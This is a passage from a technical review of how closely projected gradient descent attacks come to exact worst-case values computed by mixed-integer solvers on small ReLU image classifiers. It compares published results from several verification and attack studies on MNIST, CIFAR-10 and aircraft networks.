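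Wang and colleagues' proof that training converges also relies on concavity, since it assumes that the loss is strongly concave in every perturbation ball. That assumption is hard to reconcile with ReLU networks and the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and the scores are linear in the input within each linear region, so the loss is convex there.

With ReLU networks, the gap can also be large close to a maximum. For example, a network with two ReLUs can compute −|x| on the interval from −1 to 1, which is concave and has its maximum of 0 at x = 0. At x = 0.001 the output is within 0.001 of the maximum, but the slope is −1 and the gap is 1.001. The resulting upper bound is valid but far too high, because the linear model continues the same slope past the kink at zero. An attack that stops only when the gap is small may therefore never stop at a peak of this kind. A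 large gap at the end of a run is a reason to try smaller steps or a different update, but it doesn't prove that the output can increase much further.

### When a loss curve levels off

Many studies use neither test and only check that the loss has stopped rising. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded attacks step by step on a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Durgule compared an ordinarily trained model with two adversarially trained ones, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each model was attacked on 3,000 correctly classified images, with 20 steps of size ε/4 from one random start per image. The average loss levelled off before the last step, and Durgule concluded that 20 steps were enough to approximate convergence.

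That is reasonable evidence that more steps of the same size would have added little on average. It is weaker evidence about any single image, because an average over 3,000 curves can be flat while some of them are still rising. It also doesn't show that the step size was right, since runs with a fixed step size can level off at too low a loss, as they did in Croce and Hein's comparison. Most importantly, a run from a single start climbs a single peak, and its curve levels off near the top whether or not a higher peak exists. Durgule used three restarts to measure robust accuracy, but not for the loss curves.

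Durgule also argues that similar loss curves can hide very different levels of robustness, but the comparison given doesn't support this because it mixes losses from attacks at ε = 0.1 with accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. The two adversarially trained models ended at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440 at ε = 0.1, and their robust accuracies at that ε were about as similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. Their accuracies differed widely only at ε = 0.2, where they were 8.35% and 68.24%. The general warning about reading too much into a smooth curve is still sound.

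### Tolerances in the exact value

"Exact" solvers have tolerances too, so showing that a PGD value matches M to within 10⁻⁴ requires a solver value for M that is at least that accurate.

A MILP solver tracks the best value it has found and a proven upper bound on the maximum. It stops when the difference between them is within a set tolerance, called the optimality gap. With a relative gap of 0.01% and a maximum around 5, M is uncertain by up to 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times Soletskyi and Dalrymple's stopping tolerance. Stopping at a time limit can leave a much larger range. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a MILP solver up to an hour per problem. For one adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 100 units, this established only that the robust error at ε = 0.1 was between 16.25% and 34.37%.

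Solvers also accept solutions that violate the constraints by up to a small feasibility tolerance. In a standard MILP encoding, each unstable ReLU has a variable a that should be 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. One constraint limits the unit's output to u·a, where u is an upper bound on its input. If the solver accepts a = 10⁻⁵ as zero and u is 100, a unit that should be off can still output 10⁻³. The solver may then report a maximum that the network cannot produce. Running the network on the input the solver found exposes this error in the best solution, but the proven upper limit has no equally simple check.

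Studies of minimum adversarial distortion add another tolerance, because they look for a radius by binary search. Salman and colleagues ran PGD at a trial radius, shrank the radius if the attack succeeded, enlarged it if the attack failed, and stopped once the change was below 10⁻⁵. This precisely locates the radius at which PGD starts to succeed, but the smallest radius that contains an adversarial example may be well below it.

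The searches for two slower certified bounds used a stopping tolerance of 5% of the radius that the fastest method had certified. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, trained to be easy to certify, the fastest method gave an average radius of 0.15317, and both slower methods gave 0.16083. The second figure is exactly 5% larger, so the tolerance seems to have determined the reported improvement, and the true improvement remains unknown.

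Computers round the result of nearly every operation, so the final result can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that no complete floating-point verifier available at the time could guarantee its answers. It suggests using MILP solvers that always round in the safe direction, or networks that compute with coarser numbers that a verifier can represent exactly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that even sound verifiers prove bounds for an idealised full-precision network, while the deployed network rounds.

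Rounding error is usually a minor concern for a small network with moderate weights, since each single-precision operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. It matters more when weights are large or a margin is very close to zero. In a comparison at the level of 10⁻⁴, the solver's optimality gap and feasibility tolerance are more likely to matter than rounding, and a claimed match is hard to interpret without knowing them.

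## How many adversarial examples PGD misses on networks that can be solved exactly

On some networks, an exact solver can decide for every test image whether the perturbation ball contains an adversarial example, so we can count the images where one exists but PGD fails to find it. Tjeng and colleagues did this for handwritten-digit classifiers with 400 and 4,804 ReLUs. PGD found an adversarial example for 57% to 89% of the images that had one, and it did worst at the largest radius.

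### Encoding a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

A linear program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and solvers handle even large ones quickly. A MILP also contains variables that must be whole numbers, which makes it much harder. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, but the ReLUs are not. Each unstable ReLU therefore gets a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input y lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and its output is z, the constraints are

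z ≥ y

z ≥ 0

z ≤ u·a

z ≤ y − l·(1 − a)

a = 0 or a = 1

When a = 0, the second and third constraints force z to be 0, and the first then requires y to be at most 0. The fourth has no effect, because y is never below l. When a = 1, the first and fourth constraints force z to equal y, and the second then requires y to be at least 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the input-output pairs of the ReLU.

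An ℓ∞ ball adds two linear constraints per input. An ℓ2 ball makes the problem quadratic, which requires a different kind of solver. The solver finds the exact value M by maximising the network's output. It can also determine whether an image is open to attack by searching the ball for a point where some wrong class scores higher than the true class, using a few more binary variables to identify the highest-scoring wrong class.

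The solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The output z can then rise as high as u(y − l)/(u − l), the upper line that Weng and colleagues use, so the result is an upper bound on M. If some a comes out as a fraction, the solver solves two copies of the problem, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. It drops any copy whose upper bound is no higher than the value at the best point found so far. The toy network from the first section, f(x) = max(x, 0) + 2·max(−x, 0), needs no split because its first linear program has its maximum at x = −1, where both binary variables are already whole numbers, and returns the exact value of 2.

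### Removing stable units

Stable units need no binary variable. To find them, the solver first needs a range for each unit's input.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which combines the extremes of the previous layer's ranges. For example, if a first-layer unit has input 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.4 and the ball is centred on the origin, the input ranges from −0.1 to 0.9 at ε = 0.1, so the unit is unstable. At ε = 0.05 the range is 0.15 to 0.65, so the unit is always on.

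These ranges are exact in the first layer but often too wide in later ones, because interval arithmetic ignores that units depend on the same inputs. Suppose two units both output x + 1, where x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. A linear program over all the earlier layers accounts for the shared input but takes more computation, so Tjeng and colleagues run it only on units that interval arithmetic leaves unstable.

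Using the faster method first reduced the average time per image from 7.77 to 3.52 seconds on the 4,804-ReLU network for ε = 0.1. Computing the ranges over all possible images instead of over the ball raised the average to 57.96 seconds. Within the ball, an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs remained unstable. The solver also ruled out an average of 6.57 digits per image because their scores could never be the highest. For more than 95% of the images, it then finished without any splits.

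### PGD compared with exact robust errors

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and the exact solver on the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images, with ℓ∞ balls and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. For five combinations of network and radius, the solver determined whether each image had an adversarial example within the radius. Four of these combinations use convolutional networks with 4,804 ReLUs, a separate one for each radius. These networks were trained with a method by Kolter and Wong (2017) that minimises a certified upper bound on the worst-case loss. The fifth uses a network with two hidden layers of 200 units that was adversarially trained with PGD.

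| ReLUs | ε | Clean error | Robust error found by PGD | Exact robust error | Share of attackable images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,804 | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 4,804 | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 4,804 | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 4,804 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |

The last column is PGD's robust error divided by the exact robust error, after subtracting the clean error from both. In the first row this is 2.22% divided by 2.49%, or 89%.

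PGD missed adversarial examples for 27 images at ε = 0.1, 114 at 0.2, 309 at 0.3 and 976 at 0.4. On the 400-ReLU network, it missed them for 71 images. As expected of an exact method, the solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had found one.

The paper calls PGD a strong attack but does not give the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts used for these figures. A better-tuned attack might have missed fewer images.

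The exact solver also needs enough time to outperform PGD. Tjeng and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi, then repeated the ε = 0.1 experiment with the free solver GLPK. GLPK ran out of time on almost 4% of the images and found a robust error of only 3.50%, less than PGD's 4.11%.

### Radius, size and training

The four convolutional networks all have the same number of ReLUs, so size can't explain why PGD's share fell from 89% to 57%. The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't explain the drop well either. It averaged 121, 116, 151 and 173 at the four radii, so it fell slightly between the first two while PGD's share dropped by seven percentage points. A network can evidently become much harder for PGD without becoming much harder to solve exactly, since the exact solver took 3.52 seconds per image at ε = 0.1 and 5.07 seconds at ε = 0.4.

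The radius is the most obvious explanation, but the training changed along with it. Each network was trained to resist perturbations of its own radius, and clean error rose from 1.89% to 26.13% across the networks. PGD may also have searched the larger balls less thoroughly, because with a fixed step size it needs four times as many steps to cross a ball of radius 0.4 as one of radius 0.1. We can't check whether this mattered without the attack settings.

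Results from Tjeng and colleagues suggest that network size has no consistent effect on the share of attackable images PGD finds. They tested a convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs on which the solver settled nearly every image. At ε = 0.1, PGD found 92% to 93% of the attackable images, slightly more than on the smaller networks. At ε = 0.3, it found 66%, compared with 79% on the 4,804-ReLU network.

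One of PGD's worst results at ε = 0.1 came from a small network with one hidden layer of 500 units, which Raghunathan and colleagues certified. The network's robust error is between 14.36% and 30.81%, but PGD found an error of only 11.51%, so it found at most 72% of the attackable images. About 298 of the 500 ReLUs were unstable, a far larger share than in the other networks. This fits the argument that PGD works best on nearly linear networks, though this network was also trained differently.

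Testing a single network at several radii separates the effect of radius from the effect of training. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They trained networks by minimising a bound from interval arithmetic and tested one of them at three radii. They also trained separate networks for three radii with a later version of Kolter and Wong's method. Their PGD attack used 200 steps and 10 restarts. They counted an image as attackable if their solver could not settle it within the time limit, so the exact errors below are upper limits, and PGD may find a larger share of the attackable images than calculated here.

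| Training | ε | Clean error | PGD | Exact error, at most | Share found, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, one network | 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | 79% |
| | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 70% |
| | 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | 66% |
| Kolter and Wong's approach, separate networks | 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% | 94% |
| | 0.2 | 3.22% | 6.93% | 7.27% | 92% |
| | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% | 94% |

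On the single network, the guaranteed share falls as the ball grows, with no change in training. This suggests that radius has an effect, but the solver may have run out of time more often at the larger radii, which could also explain the fall. The separate networks show no decline up to ε = 0.3. Their training resembled that of Tjeng and colleagues' networks, on which PGD found only 79% at that radius. The networks are not identical, but the difference in results suggests that a weak attack caused some of the misses in the earlier table.

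Radii are also hard to compare across data sets. Tjeng and colleagues used ε = 2/255 for a CIFAR-10 network, about a thirteenth of the smallest MNIST radius. PGD found 82% to 85% of the attackable images for that network, a smaller share than the 89% it found for the MNIST network at ε = 0.1.

### Networks the solver could not settle

These comparisons mostly cover networks that are easy to solve, which may also be easy for PGD. Tjeng and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network with the same 4,804-ReLU architecture. About 546 of its ReLUs were unstable. The solver took 136 seconds per image on average and established only that the robust error at ε = 0.1 was between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD found an error of 4.10%, so it could have found anywhere from 50% to 97% of the attackable images.

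Gowal and colleagues had even less success with adversarially trained networks. On one of them, PGD found a robust error of 3.73% at ε = 0.3, but their solver could not rule out an error of 100% within the time limit. People rely on PGD most often to measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks, and these experiments leave its miss rate on them largely unknown.

### Misses near the edge of the ball

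In an appendix, Tjeng and colleagues examine which images PGD misses. For each of four convolutional networks, they grouped the attackable images by minimum adversarial distortion, in bins 0.01 wide, and ran PGD on each image from one random start. PGD was very successful when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image. Its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε, the radius of the ball.

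They explain this with basins of attraction. If the nearest adversarial example is close to the centre, adversarial examples probably fill more of the ball, so more starting points should lead to one. The experiment confirms the trend but doesn't measure the basins. The volume of adversarial examples can't be the whole explanation, because on a linear function PGD reaches even a tiny adversarial region from every start.

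Another explanation follows from the attack shortfall, M minus the PGD value, where M is now the largest margin. PGD misses an attackable image when M is above zero but the PGD value is not, so a miss requires a shortfall of at least M. When the nearest adversarial example is almost at the edge, M is usually only just above zero, and a tiny shortfall is enough for a miss. When it is near the centre, M can be much larger, and PGD can fall well short of M and still succeed.

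The number of misses therefore depends both on how many images are borderline and on how good the search is. A network with many borderline images will have many misses even if PGD comes very close to M on all of them. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie near the edge.

The reverse can also happen, with PGD far below M on an image that the count gets right. Three invented images show the possibilities.

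| Exact largest margin | PGD value | Shortfall | Verdict from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.10 | 4.90 | attackable, which is correct |
| −0.10 | −6.00 | 5.90 | robust, which is correct |
| 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.06 | robust, which is wrong |

PGD's only wrong verdict comes where its value falls short of M by the least. PGD could correctly classify every image in a study as robust or attackable even if its values were far below M. The 89% in Tjeng and colleagues' results is therefore not evidence that PGD reaches 89% of M. Using the PGD value in place of M, as Soletskyi and Dalrymple do, requires a comparison of the two values.

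### One digit that PGD missed

Gowal and colleagues' 2018 paper examines one miss in detail, on a handwritten eight (number 1,365 in the MNIST test set) with ε = 0.1. The classifier is a convolutional network whose CIFAR-10 version has about 47,000 ReLUs. After 200 steps and 10 restarts, the network still classified the worst image PGD had found as an eight. A MILP solver then found an image within the same ε of the original that the network classified as a two.

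To see why PGD had failed, Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss on a flat slice of the ball passing through the original image, PGD's best image and the solver's image. They identify two causes. First, the region that the network classifies as a two lies only in one corner of the slice, and if the step size does not become small enough, the search keeps bouncing between the edges of the ball without hitting that corner. Second, the gradient over a large part of the slice points towards PGD's image instead of the solver's.

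Smaller steps could fix the first problem but not the second, because a run that follows those gradients more precisely still ends in the wrong place. The attack was also untargeted, meaning it tried to cause any misclassification. The MultiTargeted attack described earlier would use separate runs to try to make the network classify the image as a two, which might work better here, but the paper doesn't test this. A two-dimensional slice also leaves out almost all of the 784 directions a search can move in.

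A single image shows that 10 restarts can fail, but not how often. On a network of the same size, also trained with interval arithmetic, the same attack found a robust error of 2.11% at ε = 0.1. The exact error was at most 2.23%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at most 12 of the 10,000 test images.

### A search that does not follow the gradient

A different search method can find adversarial examples that PGD misses, even when the exact answer is unknown. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) did this in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* for MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs. Their attack uses a semidefinite program (SDP) to find points inside the ball, rather than to prove an upper bound.

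The method starts from the identity relu(y) = (y + |y|)/2. The absolute value |y| is the maximum of s·y over all s between −1 and 1. For hidden units that increase the margin, the attack can therefore maximise over s and the perturbation together. The objective then contains products of unknowns, which are hard to maximise. The SDP replaces each unknown with a vector and each product with an inner product, and the resulting problem is easy to solve.

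To get an image from the resulting vectors, the attack converts them into numbers by combining them with a random vector. It repeats this many times and keeps the best result. Because the conversion can produce changes larger than ε, Awasthi and colleagues solved the SDP with a much smaller limit, 7% of the real one at ε = 0.3.

At that radius they attacked an adversarially trained network with PGD, then ran their own attack on random samples of images. Their attack succeeded on 297 of 300 images where PGD had succeeded, and on 244 of 800 where PGD had failed. The network's accuracy against both attacks together was therefore about 30% lower, in relative terms, than its accuracy against PGD alone.

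At ε = 0.01, PGD succeeded on 138 test images, and the SDP attack succeeded on all of them. Awasthi and colleagues then ran the SDP attack on 100 of the images where PGD had failed, choosing those that looked easiest to attack because the network's top two scores were closest together. It succeeded on 45. At least 183 images were therefore attackable, and PGD found at most about 75% of them, even at this small radius.

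These figures may understate what PGD missed, because the SDP attack tried only the class with the second-highest score. This saved time, as each SDP took about 200 seconds to solve on a desktop computer.

The comparison may also make PGD look worse than it is. Awasthi and colleagues do not say how many steps or restarts PGD used. A network with one hidden layer should be close to linear at ε = 0.01, so missing a quarter of the attackable images suggests that the attack was weak. The SDP as printed also limits only how much each pixel changes, and doesn't keep it within the valid brightness range. Attacks on images usually enforce this range, which matters on MNIST because most pixels are completely black and can't become darker. If PGD stayed within the range and the SDP attack did not, some of the SDP attack's additional successes came from searching a larger set.

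### Stronger attacks

Many recent studies use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein put together. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the set as two versions of Auto-PGD with different objectives, plus FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the nearest misclassified point, while Square Attack makes random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Durgule notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under this test.

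AutoAttack finds adversarial examples that ordinary PGD misses. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a large CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast form of adversarial training had an accuracy of 79.81% on clean images. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. PGD thus found adversarial examples for at most about 76% of the correctly classified images that had them. The study does not give an exact robust error, so the number that AutoAttack missed is unknown.

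A certificate for the same network can limit how many adversarial examples an attack could have missed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both accuracy under AutoAttack and the accuracy that α,β-CROWN can certify, for networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs. AutoAttack can't have missed more images than the difference between the two accuracies. It may have missed far fewer, because the difference also includes robust images that α,β-CROWN could not certify in time.

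## How close the PGD value comes to the exact value

Soletskyi and Dalrymple claim that the PGD value and the exact value are "very close" on small networks, up to the stopping tolerance. Their claim is about how far the PGD value falls below the exact value, not how many adversarial examples PGD misses. Other researchers who compared attacks with exact answers have published more detail, and their results are less favourable to PGD.

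### Soletskyi and Dalrymple's check

Soletskyi and Dalrymple make this claim in one sentence of their paper, without a table or plot. They don't say how many networks they checked, how large the networks were, whether they were random or trained, which exact solver they used, or whether the ball was ℓ∞ or ℓ2. The claim may well be true, but readers have no published data to judge it by.

Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of what "small" could have meant. Soletskyi and Dalrymple asked several verifiers to prove bounds at least as good as the SDP bound on random networks, over the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. All of them began to have difficulty at around 10 inputs and 20 hidden units per layer. Finding M is usually harder than proving such a bound, because the SDP bound normally lies some way above M. The exact values therefore probably came from networks with about ten inputs or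 fewer. Fewer solvers would also have been available for an exact check on the ℓ2 ball, since many verifiers accept only ℓ∞ balls.

A match to within 10⁻⁴ would mean that the search had found the highest peak or one almost as high. The stopping tolerance alone can't ensure this. Such a match is plausible with few inputs, because the attack starts from 256 random points. With very few inputs, at least one point is likely to start on the slope of the highest peak. An even grid of 256 points would have 16 positions along each axis with two inputs, about three with five inputs and fewer than two with ten. Because coverage gets worse with every added input, a match at five inputs is weak evidence that the values would also match at forty.

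A check at the smallest sizes would take little computing. A binary search takes 14 runs to narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 10⁻⁴. α,β-CROWN took 0.4 seconds per run with 5 inputs, so the search would take about six seconds, or somewhat more if the runs close to M are slower.

### Exact margins on a small MNIST network

In an appendix to *Certified Training*, Müller and colleagues compared PGD margins with exact ones on a network with two convolutional layers and one linear layer. They trained one copy with interval bound propagation (IBP), which minimises a bound from interval arithmetic over the whole perturbation ball, and another with their own method, SABR. For the first 100 MNIST test images, at ε = 0.1, they computed the exact worst-case margin with Tjeng and colleagues' MILP encoding. Their PGD attack used the margin as its objective and ran for 50 steps, with three restarts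 for each of the nine wrong classes, or 27 runs per image.

SABR also estimates the worst-case loss. It runs a short attack, places a small box around the point it finds, and applies interval arithmetic to that box alone. Here the box had a radius of 0.01, a tenth of ε. The estimate can be too low, because the box may not contain the worst point, or too high, because interval arithmetic overestimates the highest loss inside the box.

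For each network, Müller and colleagues drew histograms of the errors of PGD, SABR and IBP, with zero marking the exact value. PGD's errors are at or below zero, IBP's are at or above it, and SABR's fall on both sides. They note that the upper bounds were especially loose on the SABR-trained network, but don't say whether PGD was more accurate on one network than on the other.

They do report that SABR's estimates were generally closer to the exact margin than PGD's, with a smaller average error, even though SABR used an attack of only eight steps. PGD's error was therefore probably larger than about 10⁻⁴, since otherwise SABR's interval arithmetic on a box would have had to be even more accurate than that. This inference assumes that they averaged absolute errors. If they averaged signed errors, positive and negative errors would partly cancel, and SABR would look more accurate than it was.

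The experiment suggests that PGD fell noticeably short of the exact value, but the size of the shortfall is unclear because the text gives no average error and no typical margin to compare it with. The conditions also favoured PGD, since networks trained for certification tend to have few unstable ReLUs.

### Exact maxima on aircraft networks

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared the largest outputs that local searches found with the true maxima. Strong, Wu and colleagues extended the Marabou verifier to find a maximum instead of answering yes or no. They also obtained exact values from MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' solver, and from a binary search with the ordinary Marabou.

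Their test problems came from two families of networks:

- **ACAS Xu** is a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs each. The inputs describe an encounter between two aircraft, and each output is the predicted cost of one piece of advice to the pilot. Strong and colleagues maximised the difference between two of these costs over a box of encounters.
- **TinyTaxiNet** networks estimate where an aircraft is on a taxiway from an image of 16 by 8 pixels. The three networks have 32, 64 and 128 ReLUs. Strong and colleagues maximised the predicted sideways distance from the centre line, with pixel changes of up to 0.016, 0.04 or 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

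Each family provided 180 maximisation problems. The local searches were PGD, a single large gradient step, and L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses earlier gradients to estimate how the function curves. L-BFGS came closest to the exact maxima. Strong and colleagues call the gap between exact and approximate values potentially "substantial", citing the problems with the largest maxima. They show the values in a scatter plot, without an average error for each method. They still conclude that local search may often be close enough when nobody needs a guarantee.

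L-BFGS matched the exact values more closely than PGD did, so PGD must have fallen short of M on at least some of these problems. The PGD search was probably short, since the median run took 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.13 for the single-step attack. A better-tuned attack might have come closer to M.

The comparison may also overstate how well local search does, because it leaves out the problems that no solver finished. MIPVerify solved all 180 TinyTaxiNet problems, but the most successful solver on ACAS Xu finished only 97 of 180 within the two-hour limit.

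Of the published comparisons here, the ACAS Xu problems are most like Soletskyi and Dalrymple's setting, because they have few inputs, an output to maximise, and an input box that isn't a tiny neighbourhood of one data point. But Strong and colleagues discuss both families of problems together, so we can't tell from their account how PGD did on the five-input ACAS Xu networks alone.

### Distances to the nearest adversarial example

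Several other studies measure minimum adversarial distortion, which an attack can overestimate but not underestimate. The error in this distance roughly indicates how far the PGD value falls below the exact margin. Suppose the margin is −5 at the original image and the PGD value rises linearly with the radius, reaching zero at 1.1 times the exact distance. At the exact distance, M is 0 but the PGD value is −5 × 0.1/1.1, or about −0.45. A 10% error in the distance then corresponds to a shortfall of about 9% of the rise in the margin. This conversion is rough because real margins may not rise linearly, and it applies only at the exact minimum distance.

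In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) constructed adversarial examples that were provably the nearest to the original inputs. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), they started with an example from the Carlini–Wagner attack, then ran a binary search on the distance, using the Reluplex verifier to check whether a closer example existed. They did this for the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the coordinate changes.

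Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, report that this work tested the Carlini–Wagner attack on 90 MNIST images and a network with about 20,000 parameters. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that causes a misclassification by minimising an objective that combines both goals, whereas PGD maximises a loss inside a fixed ball, so the test doesn't measure PGD's accuracy.

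Carlini and colleagues also used the exact distances to show that adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial example 4.2 times farther away. An attack alone couldn't have shown this, because the distance it finds also grows when the attack gets worse at finding close examples.

The Carlini–Wagner attack can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, even on tiny networks. Jordan and colleagues compared it with exact ℓ2 distances for a set of MNIST digits. The exact distances were 31.6% shorter on average, so the attack's average distance was about 46% too long. They don't name the network used for this comparison, but the networks in their main experiment with exact distances have only 40 and 70 ReLUs.

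Marro and Lombardi tested PGD and six other attacks on 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. They used nine networks for each data set, with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. To get a distance from PGD, they ran a binary search on the radius and kept the nearest adversarial example found in any run. They computed the exact ℓ∞ distances with MIPVerify, to an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

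The table gives each attack's average overestimate of the distance, using the settings that Marro and Lombardi chose for strength over speed.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.98% | 19.36% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 10.90% | 19.97% |
| DeepFool | 21.59% | 6.11% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.52% | 10.67% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.50% | 508.66% |
| Single gradient step | 44.43% | 31.80% |
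| Random noise | 414.47% | 1,206.79% |
| Nearest example from any of the seven | 4.09% | 2.21% |

The Basic Iterative Method is Kurakin and colleagues' repeated gradient attack, which starts from the original image instead of a random point. Its errors are close to PGD's, as expected because the attacks are so similar. On CIFAR-10, it found an adversarial example for only 92% of the images, and its error figure covers only those images.

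By the rough conversion above, PGD's errors correspond to shortfalls of about 10% and 16% of the rise in the margin, far more than any stopping tolerance. The errors were often small in absolute terms, with PGD's distance within 1/255 (one brightness level) of the exact distance for 52% of the MNIST images and 77% of the CIFAR-10 images. But the CIFAR-10 distances are tiny, so even an error below one brightness level can be a large percentage of the distance.

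Taking more steps barely helped PGD on CIFAR-10 but helped much more on MNIST. Marro and Lombardi also ran PGD with 200 steps instead of 5,000, each ten times as large, and the errors were 16.23% on MNIST and 20.18% on CIFAR-10. DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves towards the nearest predicted class boundary, did much better than either version of PGD on CIFAR-10. A gradient-based method could therefore find much closer adversarial examples, which PGD missed because of how it searched.

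Combining attacks helped on both data sets because different attacks failed on different images. PGD contributed little to the combination. Without it, the error would have been 4.26% instead of 4.09% on MNIST, and 2.50% instead of 2.21% on CIFAR-10.

These averages leave out images for which MIPVerify couldn't prove that it had found the nearest adversarial example. On average this excluded 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, but for one CIFAR-10 network it excluded 44%. If the attacks do worse on the excluded images, the true average errors are larger.

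Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack with a large error can still be useful if the error is consistent, because one can correct for it. A straight-line fit between PGD's distances and the exact ones had an average R² of 0.975 on MNIST and 0.952 on CIFAR-10. For the seven attacks combined, R² was above 0.99 on both. But a corrected distance is an estimate and no longer a bound in either direction, and fitting the line requires exact distances. Marro and Lombardi also warn that their results may not carry over to other data or other defended networks.

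### What counts as a small network

"Small" can mean few parameters, few inputs, few unstable ReLUs or a small ball radius. These quantities don't always increase together, as Marro and Lombardi's six architectures show. The errors below are for the nearest adversarial example found by any of the seven attacks, because their tables give PGD's error only as an average over networks. The ReLU counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

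| Network | Parameters | ReLUs | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with stable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 100 | 1.51% | 2.48% | 2.14% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 256 | 3.38% | 4.34% | 4.80% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 288 | 4.52% | 8.76% | 4.84% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1,800 | 1.62% | 4.42% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 980 | 1.44% | 3.17% | 1.38% |
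| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 464 | 2.11% | 3.10% | 2.35% |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of the error. Of the three MNIST networks, MNIST A has by far the most parameters but the smallest errors. It also has the fewest ReLUs, and on MNIST the error rises with the number of ReLUs under every training method. That pattern doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, where the network with 1,800 ReLUs has the largest error under adversarial training but the smallest in the last column.

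The training method had a more consistent effect. Adversarial training increased the error on all six architectures compared with standard training. Adding a penalty that encourages ReLUs to stay stable and removing small weights (last column) reduced the error on five of the six compared with adversarial training alone. This fits the idea that attacks get closer to the exact value when fewer ReLUs can switch, but these changes also made the networks less accurate. On CIFAR-10 A, clean accuracy fell from 50.77% to 32.85%, so the network may have become simpler in other ways too.

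The evidence on input dimension is mixed. PGD's error was larger on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 inputs, than on MNIST, whose images have 784, but the error of the seven attacks combined was smaller on CIFAR-10. The data, architectures and typical distances also differ between the two datasets, so neither result isolates the effect of dimension.

None of these comparisons reports the separate effect of radius. Müller and colleagues kept the architecture and radius fixed and varied only the training. Strong and colleagues varied the number of ReLUs, the number of inputs and the radius, but didn't break down PGD's errors by any of them. Marro and Lombardi measured the distance at which an attack first succeeds, so they didn't set a radius in advance. None of the studies supports a size below which one can assume that PGD finds M.

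Soletskyi and Dalrymple's networks have few parameters and inputs, but they can have a high share of unstable ReLUs. A network with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 units has 1,291 parameters, fewer than any that Marro and Lombardi tested. In a ball of radius 1 around the origin, a first-layer unit without a bias is always unstable, because its input changes sign when x becomes −x. A small bias rarely prevents this.

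## Small networks on which gradient search fails

Even a network with a single ReLU can defeat PGD. Take ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = relu(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ − 9)

The exact value is 1, at the corner where every input is 1. The output and its gradient are zero wherever the inputs sum to less than 9, so a run moves only if it starts close to that corner. A random start is that close with probability 1/(10! × 2¹⁰), or about one in 3.7 billion, so an attack with 256 restarts will almost certainly return 0. Interval arithmetic gives the exact value immediately, because the sum can't exceed 10.

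A second ReLU can replace the flat region with a misleading slope:

f(x) = 3·relu(Σxᵢ − 9) + 0.1·relu(10 − Σxᵢ)

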